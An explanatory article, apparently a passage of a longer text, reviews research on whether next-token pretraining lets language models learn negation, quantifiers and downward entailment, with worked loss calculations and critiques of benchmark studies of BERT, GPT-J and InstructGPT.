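# Can next-token pretraining teach language models negation, quantification and downward entailment?

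## What is next-token pretraining, and what do negation and quantifiers do to meaning?

A language model is a computer system that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In English, tokens are mostly whole words and sometimes parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "of" close to zero. To write text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Chatbots answer questions the same way, by producing a likely continuation of a text that contains the question.

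Language models learn most of what they know about language in pretraining, by predicting text. Nobody tells a model during pretraining what "not" means, or that a claim about every dog also applies to poodles. Researchers disagree about whether prediction alone can teach such things, and some blame pretraining itself for the mistakes that models make with negation. The disagreement depends on what pretraining rewards and on how words like "not", "every" and "few" change the meaning of a sentence.

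### The pretraining objective

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. At each position, the model receives the actual text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty, or loss, for that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

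For a text of T tokens, Jurafsky and Martin define the loss as the average of these penalties:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), summing over t = 1 to T

Here wₜ is the token at position t, and the vertical bar means "given". *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses the same average and calls next-token prediction the fundamental training objective of modern language models.

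The example below shows the arithmetic for a short sentence, using invented probabilities. The logarithms are base 2, so the penalties are in bits.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | The | 1/8 | 3 |
| The | dog | 1/64 | 6 |
| The dog | did | 1/16 | 4 |
| The dog did | not | 1/2 | 1 |
| The dog did not | bark | 1/8 | 3 |

The penalties add up to 17, and dividing by five tokens gives a loss of 3.4 bits. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. If the probability of "bark" rose to 1/4, its penalty would fall to 2 and the loss to 3.2.

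This calculation does not depend on whether the sentence is true, or on how the model divided the other 7/8 at the last position among the words that did not appear. Suppose a second model takes less account of "not" and gives "bark" only 1/16. Its penalty for that token is 4 bits, and its average is 3.6. Overlooking "not" raises the penalty only to the extent that "not" changes the probabilities of the words that follow. In a sentence where much the same words would follow either way, the increase is close to zero.

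Pretraining needs no human labels, because the right answer is always the next token in the text. The text still contains a good deal of information about meaning. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by flowers", where predicting the last word could help a model learn that roses are a kind of flower. From "The room wasn't just big it was enormous", a model could learn that "enormous" is stronger than "big" on the same scale.

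### Masked models, base models and instruction-tuned models

Some pretrained models learned by masked language modelling instead of next-token prediction. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, training hides a word in a text and the model guesses it from the words on both sides. The best-known masked model is BERT, from 2018. To fill the blank in "No ___ barked at the postman", a masked model can use "barked at the postman" as well as "No", while a next-token model can use only "No".

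Almost all modern language models are now trained by next-token prediction, according to Princeton NLP's *Large Language Models* (2026), a lecture from Princeton University's natural language processing course. The lecture gives BERT's size as 110 or 330 million parameters, which is about a thousandth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Because BERT is much smaller and was trained with a different objective, it would be rash to blame next-token prediction for its failures.

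Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use "base model" for a model that has been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions or match human preferences. Base models continue a text and do not reliably follow instructions in it. An early GPT model, given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog", produced "The small dog crossed the road."

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, deals with this by training the model further on instructions paired with good responses. The loss is of the same kind as in pretraining. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) writes it as −Σ log p(y | x), where x is a prompt and y the response. The one technical change, described in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that the program sets the loss on the prompt to zero, so only the response tokens count. An instruction-tuned model that handles negation better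 than its base model may therefore have improved because it was trained on different text, rather than because of a new objective.

Later stages of training depart from next-token prediction. In preference alignment, the model learns to favour responses that people or another model chose over ones they rejected. Developers now also commonly use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers to problems a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

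Instruction data also make it harder to tell what a model learned from pretraining. Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of about 1,600 tasks, includes 25 datasets of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A model tuned on them has been trained on the skill being tested, so its success is weak evidence of what it learned from ordinary text. A base model avoids this problem, but it may fail only because it did not treat the prompt as a question.

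### Entailment, and how "not" reverses it

Sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every situation in which A is true. If we represent each sentence as the set of situations that make it true, then A entails B when the set for A is contained in the set for B.

If dogs and cats are the only pets, there are four possible situations: Ann owns a dog, a cat, both or neither. "Ann owns a dog" is true in two of them (dog only, and both). "Ann owns an animal" is true in those two and also in the cat-only situation. Every situation that makes the first sentence true also makes the second true, so the first entails the second. The reverse does not hold, because Ann might own only a cat.

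"Not" replaces a set with its complement, that is, with all the situations outside it. "Ann does not own a dog" is true in two situations, cat only and neither. "Ann does not own an animal" is true in just one, neither. This time the animal sentence has the smaller set, and it lies inside the other, so "Ann does not own an animal" entails "Ann does not own a dog". The reversal is perfectly general. If one set lies inside another, whatever is outside the larger one must be outside the smaller one too:

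if A ⊆ B, then not-B ⊆ not-A

A second negation reverses the direction of entailment again. "It is not true that Ann does not own a dog" entails "It is not true that Ann does not own an animal."

Linguists call "animal" a hypernym of "dog", meaning a more general word for the same thing, and "dog" a hyponym of "animal". A position in a sentence is upward-entailing if a more general term can replace a more specific one there and a true sentence will stay true. The object of "owns" is upward-entailing. The object of "does not own" is downward-entailing, because there a more specific term can replace a more general one. The direction depends on which part of the sentence the negation applies to, not on whether the sentence contains "not". In "The woman who does not smoke owns a dog", the negation applies only to the smoking, so it still follows that she owns an animal.

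### Quantifiers as relations between sets

A quantifier is an expression such as "every", "some" or "most" that relates two sets. In "Every dog barked", the first set, A, contains the dogs and the second, B, contains the things that barked. The idea is at least implicit in Aristotle, and Gottlob Frege made it explicit in the nineteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) gives the standard definitions:

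- "Every A is B" is true when A ⊆ B, so that all of A lies inside B.
- "Some A is B" is true when A ∩ B is not empty: the sets overlap.
- "No A is B" is true when A ∩ B is empty.
- "Most As are B" is true when A ∩ B has more members than A − B, that is, when more As are B than are not.

If six dogs out of ten barked, "some" and "most" give true sentences, and "every" and "no" give false ones.

"Few" is hard to define this way because the standard changes with the subject. Five failures among a hundred students may be few, but nobody would say that few flights crashed if five in a hundred did. A workable definition is that "Few As are B" is true when the share of As that are B is below a threshold set by context. *Interleaving Logic and Counting* (van Benthem and Icard, 2025) describes a related use of "many", which compares how common Bs are among the As with how common they are overall.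 "Few" can likewise mean that Bs are less common among the As than they are overall.

Each quantifier has two positions where a speaker might swap a specific term for a general one, and the direction of safe inference can differ between them. The first four rows of this table follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The row for "few" follows from the definition by shares, with the threshold held fixed.

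| Quantifier | First argument (A) | Second argument (B) |
|---|---|---|
| every | downward | upward |
| some | upward | upward |
| no | downward | downward |
| most | neither | upward |
| few | neither | downward |

"Every" creates a downward-entailing position even though it isn't a negative word. "Every dog barked" entails "Every poodle barked", which narrows the first set from dogs to poodles. It also entails "Every dog made a noise", which widens the second set from things that barked to things that made a noise. A learner who associated downward inference only with words like "not" and "no" would get the first inference wrong.

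Walsh (2026) notes in *The Generalized Quantifiers of Natural Language Are Predicatively Definable* that, in the Aristotelian tradition, "All A are B" also requires that at least one A exists. The modern definition drops this condition, so "Every unicorn barked" is true because there are no unicorns. Under the older definition, the step from "Every dog barked" to "Every poodle barked" is not strictly valid, since there might be no poodles.

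With "most", the first argument permits no inference to either a smaller or a larger set. In the earlier example, six of the ten dogs barked. If the four silent dogs are the only poodles, then most dogs barked but no poodle did, so narrowing the first set fails. If we add twenty silent cats, only six of the thirty animals barked, so widening it fails too. The second argument does permit widening. Most dogs barked, and everything that barked made a noise, so most dogs made a noise.

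"Few dogs barked" entails "Few dogs barked loudly", at least if "few" is compatible with none. Many people hear "few" as "some, but not many", and on that reading the inference fails when no dog barked loudly. The entry for its first argument is also debatable. If "few" meant fewer than some fixed number rather than a small share, that position would be downward-entailing. Test items with "few" therefore need more care than items with "no", where the right answer is rarely in doubt.

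People also find some of these inferences harder than others. The logician Jon Barwise and the linguist Robin Cooper suggested in 1981 that upward quantifiers are easier to process than downward ones. In a 2005 experiment, Geurts and Slik asked people whether such inferences were valid, and the results largely supported this suggestion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Whether a position is downward-entailing also affects which words can appear there. Negative polarity items are words, such as "any" and "ever", that are normally acceptable only in certain contexts, most of them downward-entailing. For example, "No one will ever succeed" is acceptable, but "Someone will ever succeed" is not.

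### How researchers test for these abilities

In a cloze test, the model fills a gap or continues a sentence, and the researcher compares the probabilities of candidate words. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that ends "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:", where the test is whether "positive" or "negative" is more probable as the next word. A test of negation might compare "A dog is an" with "A dog is not an" and check whether "animal" is less probable after the second. Cloze tests suit base models because they take the same form as the models' training. But "A dog is not an" has countless true endings, most of which nobody would write, so it is not obvious which word a good predictor should favour.

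Natural language inference, or NLI, asks about entailment directly. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and says whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025), in a survey of test sets for language understanding, reproduce some examples from the GLUE benchmark of 2018. With the premise "Everyone has a set of principles to live by", the hypothesis that someone has such principles gets the label "entailment". Swap the two sentences and the label becomes "neutral". Replace "someone" in the original hypothesis with "no one" and it becomes "contradiction". (The first and last labels assume that there is at least one person, which is the older condition on "every" again.)

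GLUE's diagnostic set has 1,104 such pairs, sorted by the linguistic phenomenon each one tests, including upward and downward inference. FraCaS, an older collection from 1996, covers quantifiers, negation and the direction of inference in 346 problems. AL Jallad and colleagues consider that too few to support broad conclusions.

NLI comes closest to the definition of entailment, but the model must also understand the task. One common template is "Suppose [premise] Can we infer that [hypothesis]? Yes, no, or maybe?" A model can get this wrong because it misjudges the inference or because it tends to answer "yes" whatever the sentences are, and a researcher can't tell which from the score alone.

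The remaining method measures surprisal, the negative log of the probability that a model gives a word in its context. This is the same quantity as the penalty in the training loss, so "bark" in the worked example above has a surprisal of 3 bits. Surprisal comparisons typically keep the word and change the context, whereas cloze tests usually compare different words in one context. For example, "ever" should have a lower surprisal after "No one will" than after "Someone will". If a model gave "ever" a probability of 1/32 after "No one will" and 1/1,024 after "Someone will", the surprisals would be 5 and 10 bits, and the word would be 32 times as likely after "No one will".

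Surprisal can reveal small shifts in a model's predictions, even when the top choice stays the same, and measuring it requires no question or instructions. But it combines everything that makes a word likely into one number. "No one will ever" is a common phrase, so a model could give "ever" a high probability there because those four words appeared together thousands of times in its training data, even if it could not draw any inference from general to specific.

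## Why was the pretraining objective blamed for failures on negation?

Researchers began to suspect the pretraining objective in 2019, after BERT did very badly on two sets of cloze tests containing "not". In 2023, a study of next-token models reached a similar conclusion and stated it more firmly. But the objective is only one possible cause of the wrong answers. Gaps in the training data, the size of the models and the wording of the tests could each have produced similar scores.

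### BERT and the robin

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested BERT on 72 short sentences about categories. The test compared, for example, the probabilities of "bird" and "tree" after "A robin is a" and after "A robin is not a". Both sizes of BERT always gave the true ending the higher probability in the affirmative sentences and never did in the negated ones.

The sentences came from a 1983 experiment in which Fischler and colleagues recorded people's N400, an electrical brain signal that appears about 400 milliseconds after a word and reflects how well the word fits its context. By this measure, people also found "bird" the more expected ending after "A robin is not a", although they know the sentence is false when they have a moment to think.

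BERT did much better on negated sentences that somebody might say. In "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very", the true ending is "easy" and the false one is "difficult". On sentences like this, the smaller BERT preferred the true ending 87.5% of the time and the larger BERT always did. On less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad", both scored zero. This extra set had only 16 items, eight of each kind, so a single sentence could move a score by 12.5 points. The larger model also ranked both "easy" and "difficult" among its five most likely words, with or without the negation.

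Ettinger attributed the better scores to frequency, because BERT had probably seen many more statements like the one about smokers. She attributed the bad scores to the pretraining objective. A predictive model uses whatever cues most reliably improve its predictions, and "not" often does little to help predict the next word, so the model may never learn what "not" means.

Kassner and Schütze (2019) ran a similar test on a far larger scale in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They created 42,867 negated sentences by inserting "not" or a similar word into cloze questions about facts, then compared each model's predictions with and without the negation. BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". In most groups of facts, negation hardly changed the model's ranking of possible words, and the correlation between the rankings for the two versions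 was above 0.85.

Two rankings can be highly correlated even when their top choices differ. In seven of the eight groups of facts, the larger BERT's first choice changed more than half the time when the statement was negated. Some changes were correct. For example, it completed "Lexus is owned by" with "Toyota" and "Lexus is not owned by" with "Ferrari".

Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences were too rare in the training text. To test this, they trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. The sentences described 200 subjects using ten pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "good" and "bad". For some subjects, the corpus included only the affirmative sentences or only the negated ones, and the model had to work out the others. If it had read that a subject was good, it should complete "is not" with "bad".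 The model got about 90% of the sentences in its training text right, but only 20% of those it had to work out. When the researchers then trained it to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every unseen sentence correctly.

They concluded that negation is hard to learn from unlabelled text, even when it is common. The experiment is the best early evidence that rarity alone doesn't explain the failures, but it tests more than negation, because the model also had to learn from this tiny corpus that "good" and "bad" are opposites. Choosing between "true" and "false" is also easier than finding the right adjective among twenty, so part of the jump to 100% comes from the change of task.

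### The 2023 tests of next-token models

BERT learned by filling in missing words, so its mistakes are weak evidence about next-token prediction. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested next-token models directly. They used two freely available families, GPT-Neo, including the related GPT-J (125 million to 6 billion parameters), and OPT (125 million to 6.7 billion). They also tested three larger models: GPT-3 (175 billion), its instruction-tuned relative InstructGPT, and the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5-XXL (11 billion).

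The models took six benchmarks:

- **MKR-NQ** (3,360 items) asks for a continuation of a negated fact, such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of".
- **MWR** (27,546 items) asks for a word with the opposite or a similar meaning, as in "Demand is an antonym of".
- **SAR** (2,000 items) asks whether two words, such as "superiority" and "inferiority", are antonyms or synonyms.
- **NegNLI** (4,500 items) consists of NLI pairs with "not" added to one or both sentences. It has three parts, SNLI-neg, MNLI-neg and RTE-neg, named after the datasets that supplied the original pairs.
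- **NaN-NLI** (258 items) uses negation that applies to only part of a sentence, such as "Not all people have had the opportunities you have had."
- **MoNLI** (200 items) tests inferences between specific and general terms, such as "dog" and "mammal", under negation.

For the two cloze benchmarks, MKR-NQ and MWR, the researchers used an error measure called the weighted hit rate. Each question x comes with a list of wrong answers, Wₓ. The measure takes the model's k likeliest words and calculates how much of their combined probability belongs to words on the list:

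WHRₖ(x, W) = Σ cᵢ · 1(wᵢ ∈ Wₓ) / Σ cᵢ, summing over i = 1 to k

Here wᵢ is the model's i-th most likely word, cᵢ is its probability, and 1(wᵢ ∈ Wₓ) equals 1 if the word is on the list and 0 if not. Suppose a model's top five words after "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" are "drug" (0.20), "painkiller" (0.10), "food" (0.10), "vitamin" (0.06) and "toy" (0.04). "Drug" and "painkiller" are on the list, so the weighted hit rate, where lower is better, is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6.

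GPT-Neo's hit rate on MKR-NQ stayed below 0.15 at every size, and the smallest version did best. When the researchers put the affirmative fact first ("An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of"), the hit rate rose sharply because the models tended to repeat the word they had just read. GPT-Neo scored about 50% on SAR, the same as guessing. It generally scored below chance on the NLI tests, and size made almost no difference. Adding ten solved examples to the prompt didn't noticeably improve results on SAR, and on MoNLI it helped only the 2.7-billion-parameter version.

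The table shows the scores for the largest models. The "hint" is a sentence about negation added to the prompt or, for SAR, definitions of the two terms. The last column gives the score from always choosing the most common label, where the proportions of the labels are known. The NegNLI figures come from Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), who built the benchmark in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*.

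| Test | GPT-J 6B | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT with hint | FLAN-T5-XXL with hint | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKR-NQ (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.172 | 0.195 | – | – | – |
| MWR (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.488 | 0.504 | – | – | – |
| SAR | 0.490 | 0.501 | 0.687 | 0.780 | 0.507 | 0.500 |
| SNLI-neg | 0.316 | 0.267 | 0.640 | 0.673 | 0.477 | 0.565 |
| MNLI-neg | 0.275 | 0.359 | 0.548 | 0.625 | 0.354 | 0.393 |
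| RTE-neg | 0.211 | 0.525 | 0.767 | 0.807 | 0.770 | 0.789 |
| NaN-NLI | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.647 | 0.682 | 0.376 | – |
| MoNLI | 0.500 | 0.540 | 0.470 | 0.400 | 0.500 | – |

InstructGPT scored best on SAR, NaN-NLI and all three parts of NegNLI. It did worse than GPT-3 on both cloze tests and on MoNLI, where the hint lowered its score further.

Truong and colleagues concluded that negation "is not properly captured through the current pre-training objectives" and called for new ways of training. They also urged researchers to study quantification, hedging, lexical relations and downward entailment. They did not set out their argument in steps, but it amounts to this:

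1. Next-token models fail on tests where negation decides the answer.
2. Larger models do no better.
3. Instruction-tuned models do better.
4. So the fault lies in the pretraining objective.

### Did negation cause the wrong answers?

GPT-J scored 0.211 on RTE-neg, well below the score of about 0.5 expected from guessing randomly between the test's two labels. It very probably answered "True" to every question, which would score 0.211 because the premise entails the hypothesis in exactly 21.1% of pairs. GPT-J also answered "True" to both of the sample inference questions that Truong and colleagues print.

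A model with this habit would get the same score however well it understood negation. If GPT-J had answered "False" every time, it would have scored 0.789 instead of 0.211 and beaten InstructGPT's 0.767 without the hint. Truong and colleagues describe their datasets as reasonably balanced, but nearly four-fifths of the pairs in RTE-neg have the same label. InstructGPT's score is therefore less impressive than it looks beside GPT-J's. Its scores on SNLI-neg and MNLI-neg are better evidence of a real ability, since they are clearly higher than what a constant answer would get.

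Negation also determines fewer of these answers than the argument assumes. Hossain and colleagues checked 100 pairs from each part of NegNLI and found that 56% of the negations in RTE-neg, 42% in SNLI-neg and 43% in MNLI-neg could be removed without changing the right answer. For example, the RTE-neg premise "Dr. Pridi was not forced into exile, and Field Marshal Pibul again assumed power" entails that Pibul was a field marshal, with or without the "not".

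Truong and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had found similar models, untrained on the task, to be close to chance on ordinary NLI questions. They suggest that NLI may be hard because a premise and a hypothesis rarely appear side by side in normal text. That may well be right, but it would explain failures on all NLI questions, not just those with negation. To show that negation is the problem, a researcher would have to find that a model answers the original question correctly but fails when adding "not" changes the answer.

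### What bigger and instruction-tuned models show

The strongest evidence that size does not help comes from the cloze tests, where larger GPT-Neo models had higher hit rates. But among models that ignore "not", those that know more will also have higher hit rates. For example, a model that has learned more about medicines will do worse on "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" because it is more likely to answer "painkiller". A model that knows less can pass by producing an unrelated word.

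Sample answers show this. After "Paracetamol isn't a kind of", the smallest GPT-Neo produced "muscle" and GPT-J produced "painkiller". The small model's sentence is true but is little evidence that the model understood the prompt. InstructGPT answered "NSAID", the abbreviation for a class of anti-inflammatory drugs. That sentence is also true, since doctors usually put paracetamol in a separate class, and a pharmacist might well say it.

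A rising hit rate therefore doesn't show that larger models are less sensitive to "not". Showing that would require measuring how much "not" lowers the probability of "painkiller" in models of different sizes. The trend also wasn't universal. On MWR, the OPT models improved as they grew, although their hit rates were much higher than GPT-Neo's.

The comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT is flawed in a different way, because neither was a base model. Truong and colleagues' "base GPT-3" was text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had already put through supervised fine-tuning, according to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023). Their InstructGPT was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI made by applying supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to code-davinci-002, a model for writing computer code. The two systems differ in their starting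 model, tuning data and training methods, any of which could explain why one scored 0.267 on SNLI-neg and the other 0.640.

Even a clear gain from instruction tuning would not show that the pretraining objective caused the failures on negation. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss, so if it teaches a model to handle negation, the likely reason is better examples, which would mean the original failure came from the data. Reinforcement learning does introduce a new objective, which may have helped text-davinci-003. Truong and colleagues could not separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. They point out that nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in the tuning data, and that it may have included tasks much like the tests.

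FLAN-T5-XXL was supposed to strengthen the case against the pretraining objective, because it was instruction-tuned and is about a sixteenth of the size of GPT-3. Truong and colleagues say it beat GPT-3 on most of the NLI tests, but in their published scores it did so on only two of five, SNLI-neg and RTE-neg. On all three parts of NegNLI, it scored lower than it would have by always choosing the most common label.

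Truong and colleagues also argue that next-token training does not capture the task of telling antonyms from synonyms, so models need explicit supervision for it. They cite GPT-Neo's score of about 50% on SAR, compared with the 92.5% that other researchers had got from BERT. But those researchers had trained BERT on labelled examples of the task, while GPT-Neo had at most ten examples in its prompt. The comparison shows that labelled examples help, but not whether GPT-Neo would have done as well with the same training.

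In a small experiment, ChatGPT did well on difficult items from the benchmarks, and the researchers also warned that their main findings might not hold for newer models. ChatGPT's developers had built it from a model pretrained on next-token prediction. If ChatGPT could handle these items, such pretraining at least did not prevent a model from learning to handle them later.

### How rare is negation in text?

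Another possible explanation is that the training data contains too few negated sentences for a model to learn from, whatever its objective. Hossain and colleagues found negation in 28.45% of sentences in books and in about 23% to 30% of those in online reviews and conversations. Wikipedia seems to support the explanation, with negation in only 8.69% of its sentences, but that rate is unusually low, and BERT was trained on books as well as Wikipedia.

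A shortage of negated sentences can hardly be the problem for a model trained on as much text as Llama 3.1 405B. Assuming an average of 20 tokens per sentence, its 15 trillion training tokens come to about 750 billion sentences. Even at Wikipedia's low rate, about 65 billion of those sentences would contain a negation.

Negation that a model cannot ignore without making mistakes may be scarce. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) examined eight datasets used to train and test models on tasks such as question answering. In one of them, QNLI, the model decides whether a passage answers a question. In the sample studied, 97.7% of QNLI's negations made no difference to the right answer, so a model could learn to ignore them with almost no loss of accuracy. After training on QNLI, RoBERTa, a masked model related to BERT, scored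 0.92 on items where the negation was irrelevant and 0.67 on items where it mattered.

But the scarcity of decisive negations doesn't fully explain the failures. In CommonsenseQA, more than half of the negations affected the answer, yet RoBERTa still did 24% worse on those items than on the ones where it could ignore the negation. The 2020 tests had also shown that adding data didn't always help much. After extra training on about 1,000 labelled pairs with negation from each part of NegNLI, accuracy on the RTE pairs rose from around 60% to between 84% and 88%, but accuracy on the longer and more varied MNLI pairs rose by only a few points.

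Those experiments used labelled training on a particular task, and pretraining on raw text may have different effects. Some evidence suggests that better text helps in pretraining too. *Commonsense Knowledge with Negation* (Wang, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretraining models on statements rich in negation improves their understanding of it.

### Likely continuations and true ones

The best argument against the objective is that next-token prediction rewards a model for matching what people write, and people rarely write things that are true but pointless to say. For example, hardly anyone has a reason to write "A robin is not a tree", even though it is true. This argument does not depend on the rarity of negation or on the scores of tuned models.

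People do write "A robin is not a bird" as part of a longer sentence, such as "A robin is not a bird of prey." Suppose that 1,000 texts contain "A robin is not a", and that 300 of them continue with "bird", usually followed by a qualification like "of prey", and one continues with "tree". The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these proportions, 0.3 for "bird" and 0.001 for "tree". If a model swapped the two probabilities, its loss would be about 8.2 bits higher in each of the 300 cases and 8.2 bits lower in the one, so its average loss at this position over the 1,000 texts would be about 2.5 bits higher. Yet by the standard of Ettinger's test, the swapped model passes and the model that predicts the texts better fails.

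Ettinger guarded against this by putting a full stop after the gap, so BERT had to end the sentence with a single word. Truong and colleagues gave their models only the beginning of the sentence. After "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", a next-token model can sensibly produce "drug" as the start of "drug that cures infections", but the hit rate would still count it as an error.

People also favour plausible words after "not". Albu, Dudschig and colleagues (2021), in *Does negation influence the choice of sentence continuations?*, asked people to complete "The child will eat the" and "The child will not eat the" with "yoghurt", "shellfish", "branch" or "minivan". In all four experiments, most chose the plausible food with or without the negation, even though "minivan" would be at least as good a choice for making the negated sentence true. The preference remained in a version with added questions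 that people could answer correctly only by attending to "not". The researchers conclude that people typically use negation to deny something that might well have been the case.

The comparison with robins is imperfect because a child might refuse yoghurt, but a robin is always a bird. When the obvious word would make a sentence false, people can turn to a close alternative. In one experiment in *Activation of plausible alternatives in negation processing*, German speakers completing negated sentences chose another member of the same category more often than a word from a different one. BERT's predictions partly follow this pattern. Its third choice after "A robin is not a" was "penguin", which is true and close to what a person might say, but the test covered only "bird" and "tree". Kassner and Schütze found something similar with "The capital of X is not", which BERT completed with words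 such as "listed" and "known" instead of the names of cities. They considered these answers appropriate because people write such sentences more often than ones naming a city that is not the capital.

A good predictor can fail a cloze test containing "not" because the likeliest continuation is not always the true one. Such a failure is therefore poor evidence that the model hasn't learned what "not" means, since a model that understood the word perfectly would still rank "bird" above "tree" if it predicted likely words accurately. The difference between likely and true continuations cannot explain wrong answers on NLI questions, where the likeliest reply to a clear question should be the correct one.

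In other sentences the likely word is also the true one, so the objective does reward a model for taking account of negation. Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) built a test from such sentences in *Context Matters*. They argued that the earlier tests lacked context, since someone watching an ostrich might reasonably say "Birds cannot fly." Their own items supply a small context, as in "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to". They had the model itself propose an activity for each person, so that in the hardest items the verb after "doesn't like to" was the one the model would otherwise have rated most likely. A model that ignored "doesn't" would be very likely to repeat that verb.

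Nearly all the models they tested repeated the verb much less often after a negation. The best, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on Wikipedia sentences, repeated it in about 8% of the negated items, compared with 52% when the first sentence said that the person did the activity as often as possible. BERT was less reliable. After the same extra training, its larger version wrongly repeated the verb almost 40% of the time when the verb was the model's first choice, but only about 2% of the time when it was a less likely one.

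These were masked models, and avoiding a verb that the previous sentence ruled out is much simpler than working out what a negated sentence entails. Even so, several of them belonged to the same BERT family that had failed on the robin sentences. They had learned from ordinary text to take account of "not" when it helped to predict a word, but not very robustly. When the researchers inserted "Today is Tuesday and the Sun is shining" between the two sentences, the best model's error rate rose to about 30%.

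## Why test quantifiers, hedges and word relations as well as negation?

If next-token prediction stops models from learning what "not" means, it should cause similar trouble with other words that change what a sentence implies but barely change which words are likely to follow. Quantifiers often work like this, as do hedges, which are words such as "allegedly" and "probably" that weaken a speaker's commitment to a claim. Opposites pose a related problem, because words like "lucky" and "unlucky" appear in similar sentences. Failures across all of these would point to a general weakness in learning from text, while a narrower explanation would be needed if models had trouble only with "not".

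### What these words can reveal

"Mike allegedly worked all night" does not entail that Mike worked all night, although the two sentences differ by only one word. A model that judged entailment by word overlap would wrongly accept this inference, as well as the one from "Some guests left early" to "All guests left early". Correct answers on such pairs are therefore better evidence of understanding than correct answers on pairs where word overlap gives the right answer.

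For many of these sentences, the right answer depends only on logic, whatever the subject. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call an inference logically valid if true premises guarantee a true conclusion, however we interpret the non-logical words. They could therefore write test questions with invented words, which a model cannot answer by recalling facts. For example, if a flugel was zargled whenever it was blimmed, and it was not zargled, then it was not blimmed.

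The models' rates of "yes" answers to these questions had a correlation of 0.85 with their rates for ordinary versions, so the models were responding largely to the form of the inference. Larger models generally did better, but all 29 made some basic mistakes.

The questions covered "if", "must" and "might". Logicians treat "must" and "might" as quantifiers over possible situations. "It must be raining" means that it is raining in every situation compatible with what is known, and "It might be raining" means that it is raining in at least one. "Not every dog barked" is equivalent to "Some dog did not bark", and the same rule holds here:

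not (must p) = might (not p)

So "It's not the case that Mary must have been there" and "Mary might not have been there" entail each other.

If "probably" means a probability above one half, it behaves rather like "most". Suppose six out of ten dogs barked and six ran. Most dogs barked and most dogs ran, but as few as two may have done both. Similarly, two events can each be probable without it being probable that both happen.

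These words also combine with negation and with one another. Truong and colleagues give the example of "not unattractive", which does not imply "attractive". Researchers can use such combinations to build sentences that a model is unlikely to have seen. But wrong answers are harder to interpret, because the error could come from any part of the combination. For example, to judge whether "Ann owns no animal" entails "Ann owns no dog", a model must know both that dogs are animals and what "no" does.

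### Disputed answers and doubtful tests

Specialists disagree about the logic of some of these words. In textbook logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false, so "No student will fail if she studies hard" would entail that every student will study hard. Holliday and colleagues point out that almost all philosophers and linguists reject this account of ordinary "if", yet some tests of language models still treat it as correct, so a model can lose marks for reasoning well. Holliday's team avoided this by leaving disputed inferences out of its overall scores.

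Disputed inferences can still test a model's consistency. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), Holliday's team found that GPT-4 accepted one pattern of inference with "must" but rejected the corresponding one with "might". Since "not must" and "might not" are equivalent, the two answers were inconsistent, and we can tell that at least one was wrong without deciding which.

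Other judgements depend on context or on the person. "Few" has no fixed threshold, and people disagree widely about how probable a "possible" event is. A test of such words has to compare a model's answers with people's, and it can show only whether the model's answers are typical.

A more basic objection is that these tests may not matter much. *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2023) found that models often failed to adjust their predictions to the quantifier, even though larger models kept improving on other language tasks. People also tend to favour typical words whatever the quantifier. Gupta concluded that quantifier understanding "might not be the best test" of language understanding.

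The argument shows that a model can do well on many benchmarks without handling quantifiers properly, but those benchmarks may contain few questions that depend on quantifiers, just as most negations in QNLI made no difference to the answer. Someone reading a contract still needs to know whether it covers all losses or only some. The comparison with people is a fair warning about tests based on word probabilities, but it is less relevant to direct questions, which people can stop and think about.

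### "Allegedly" and other adverbs

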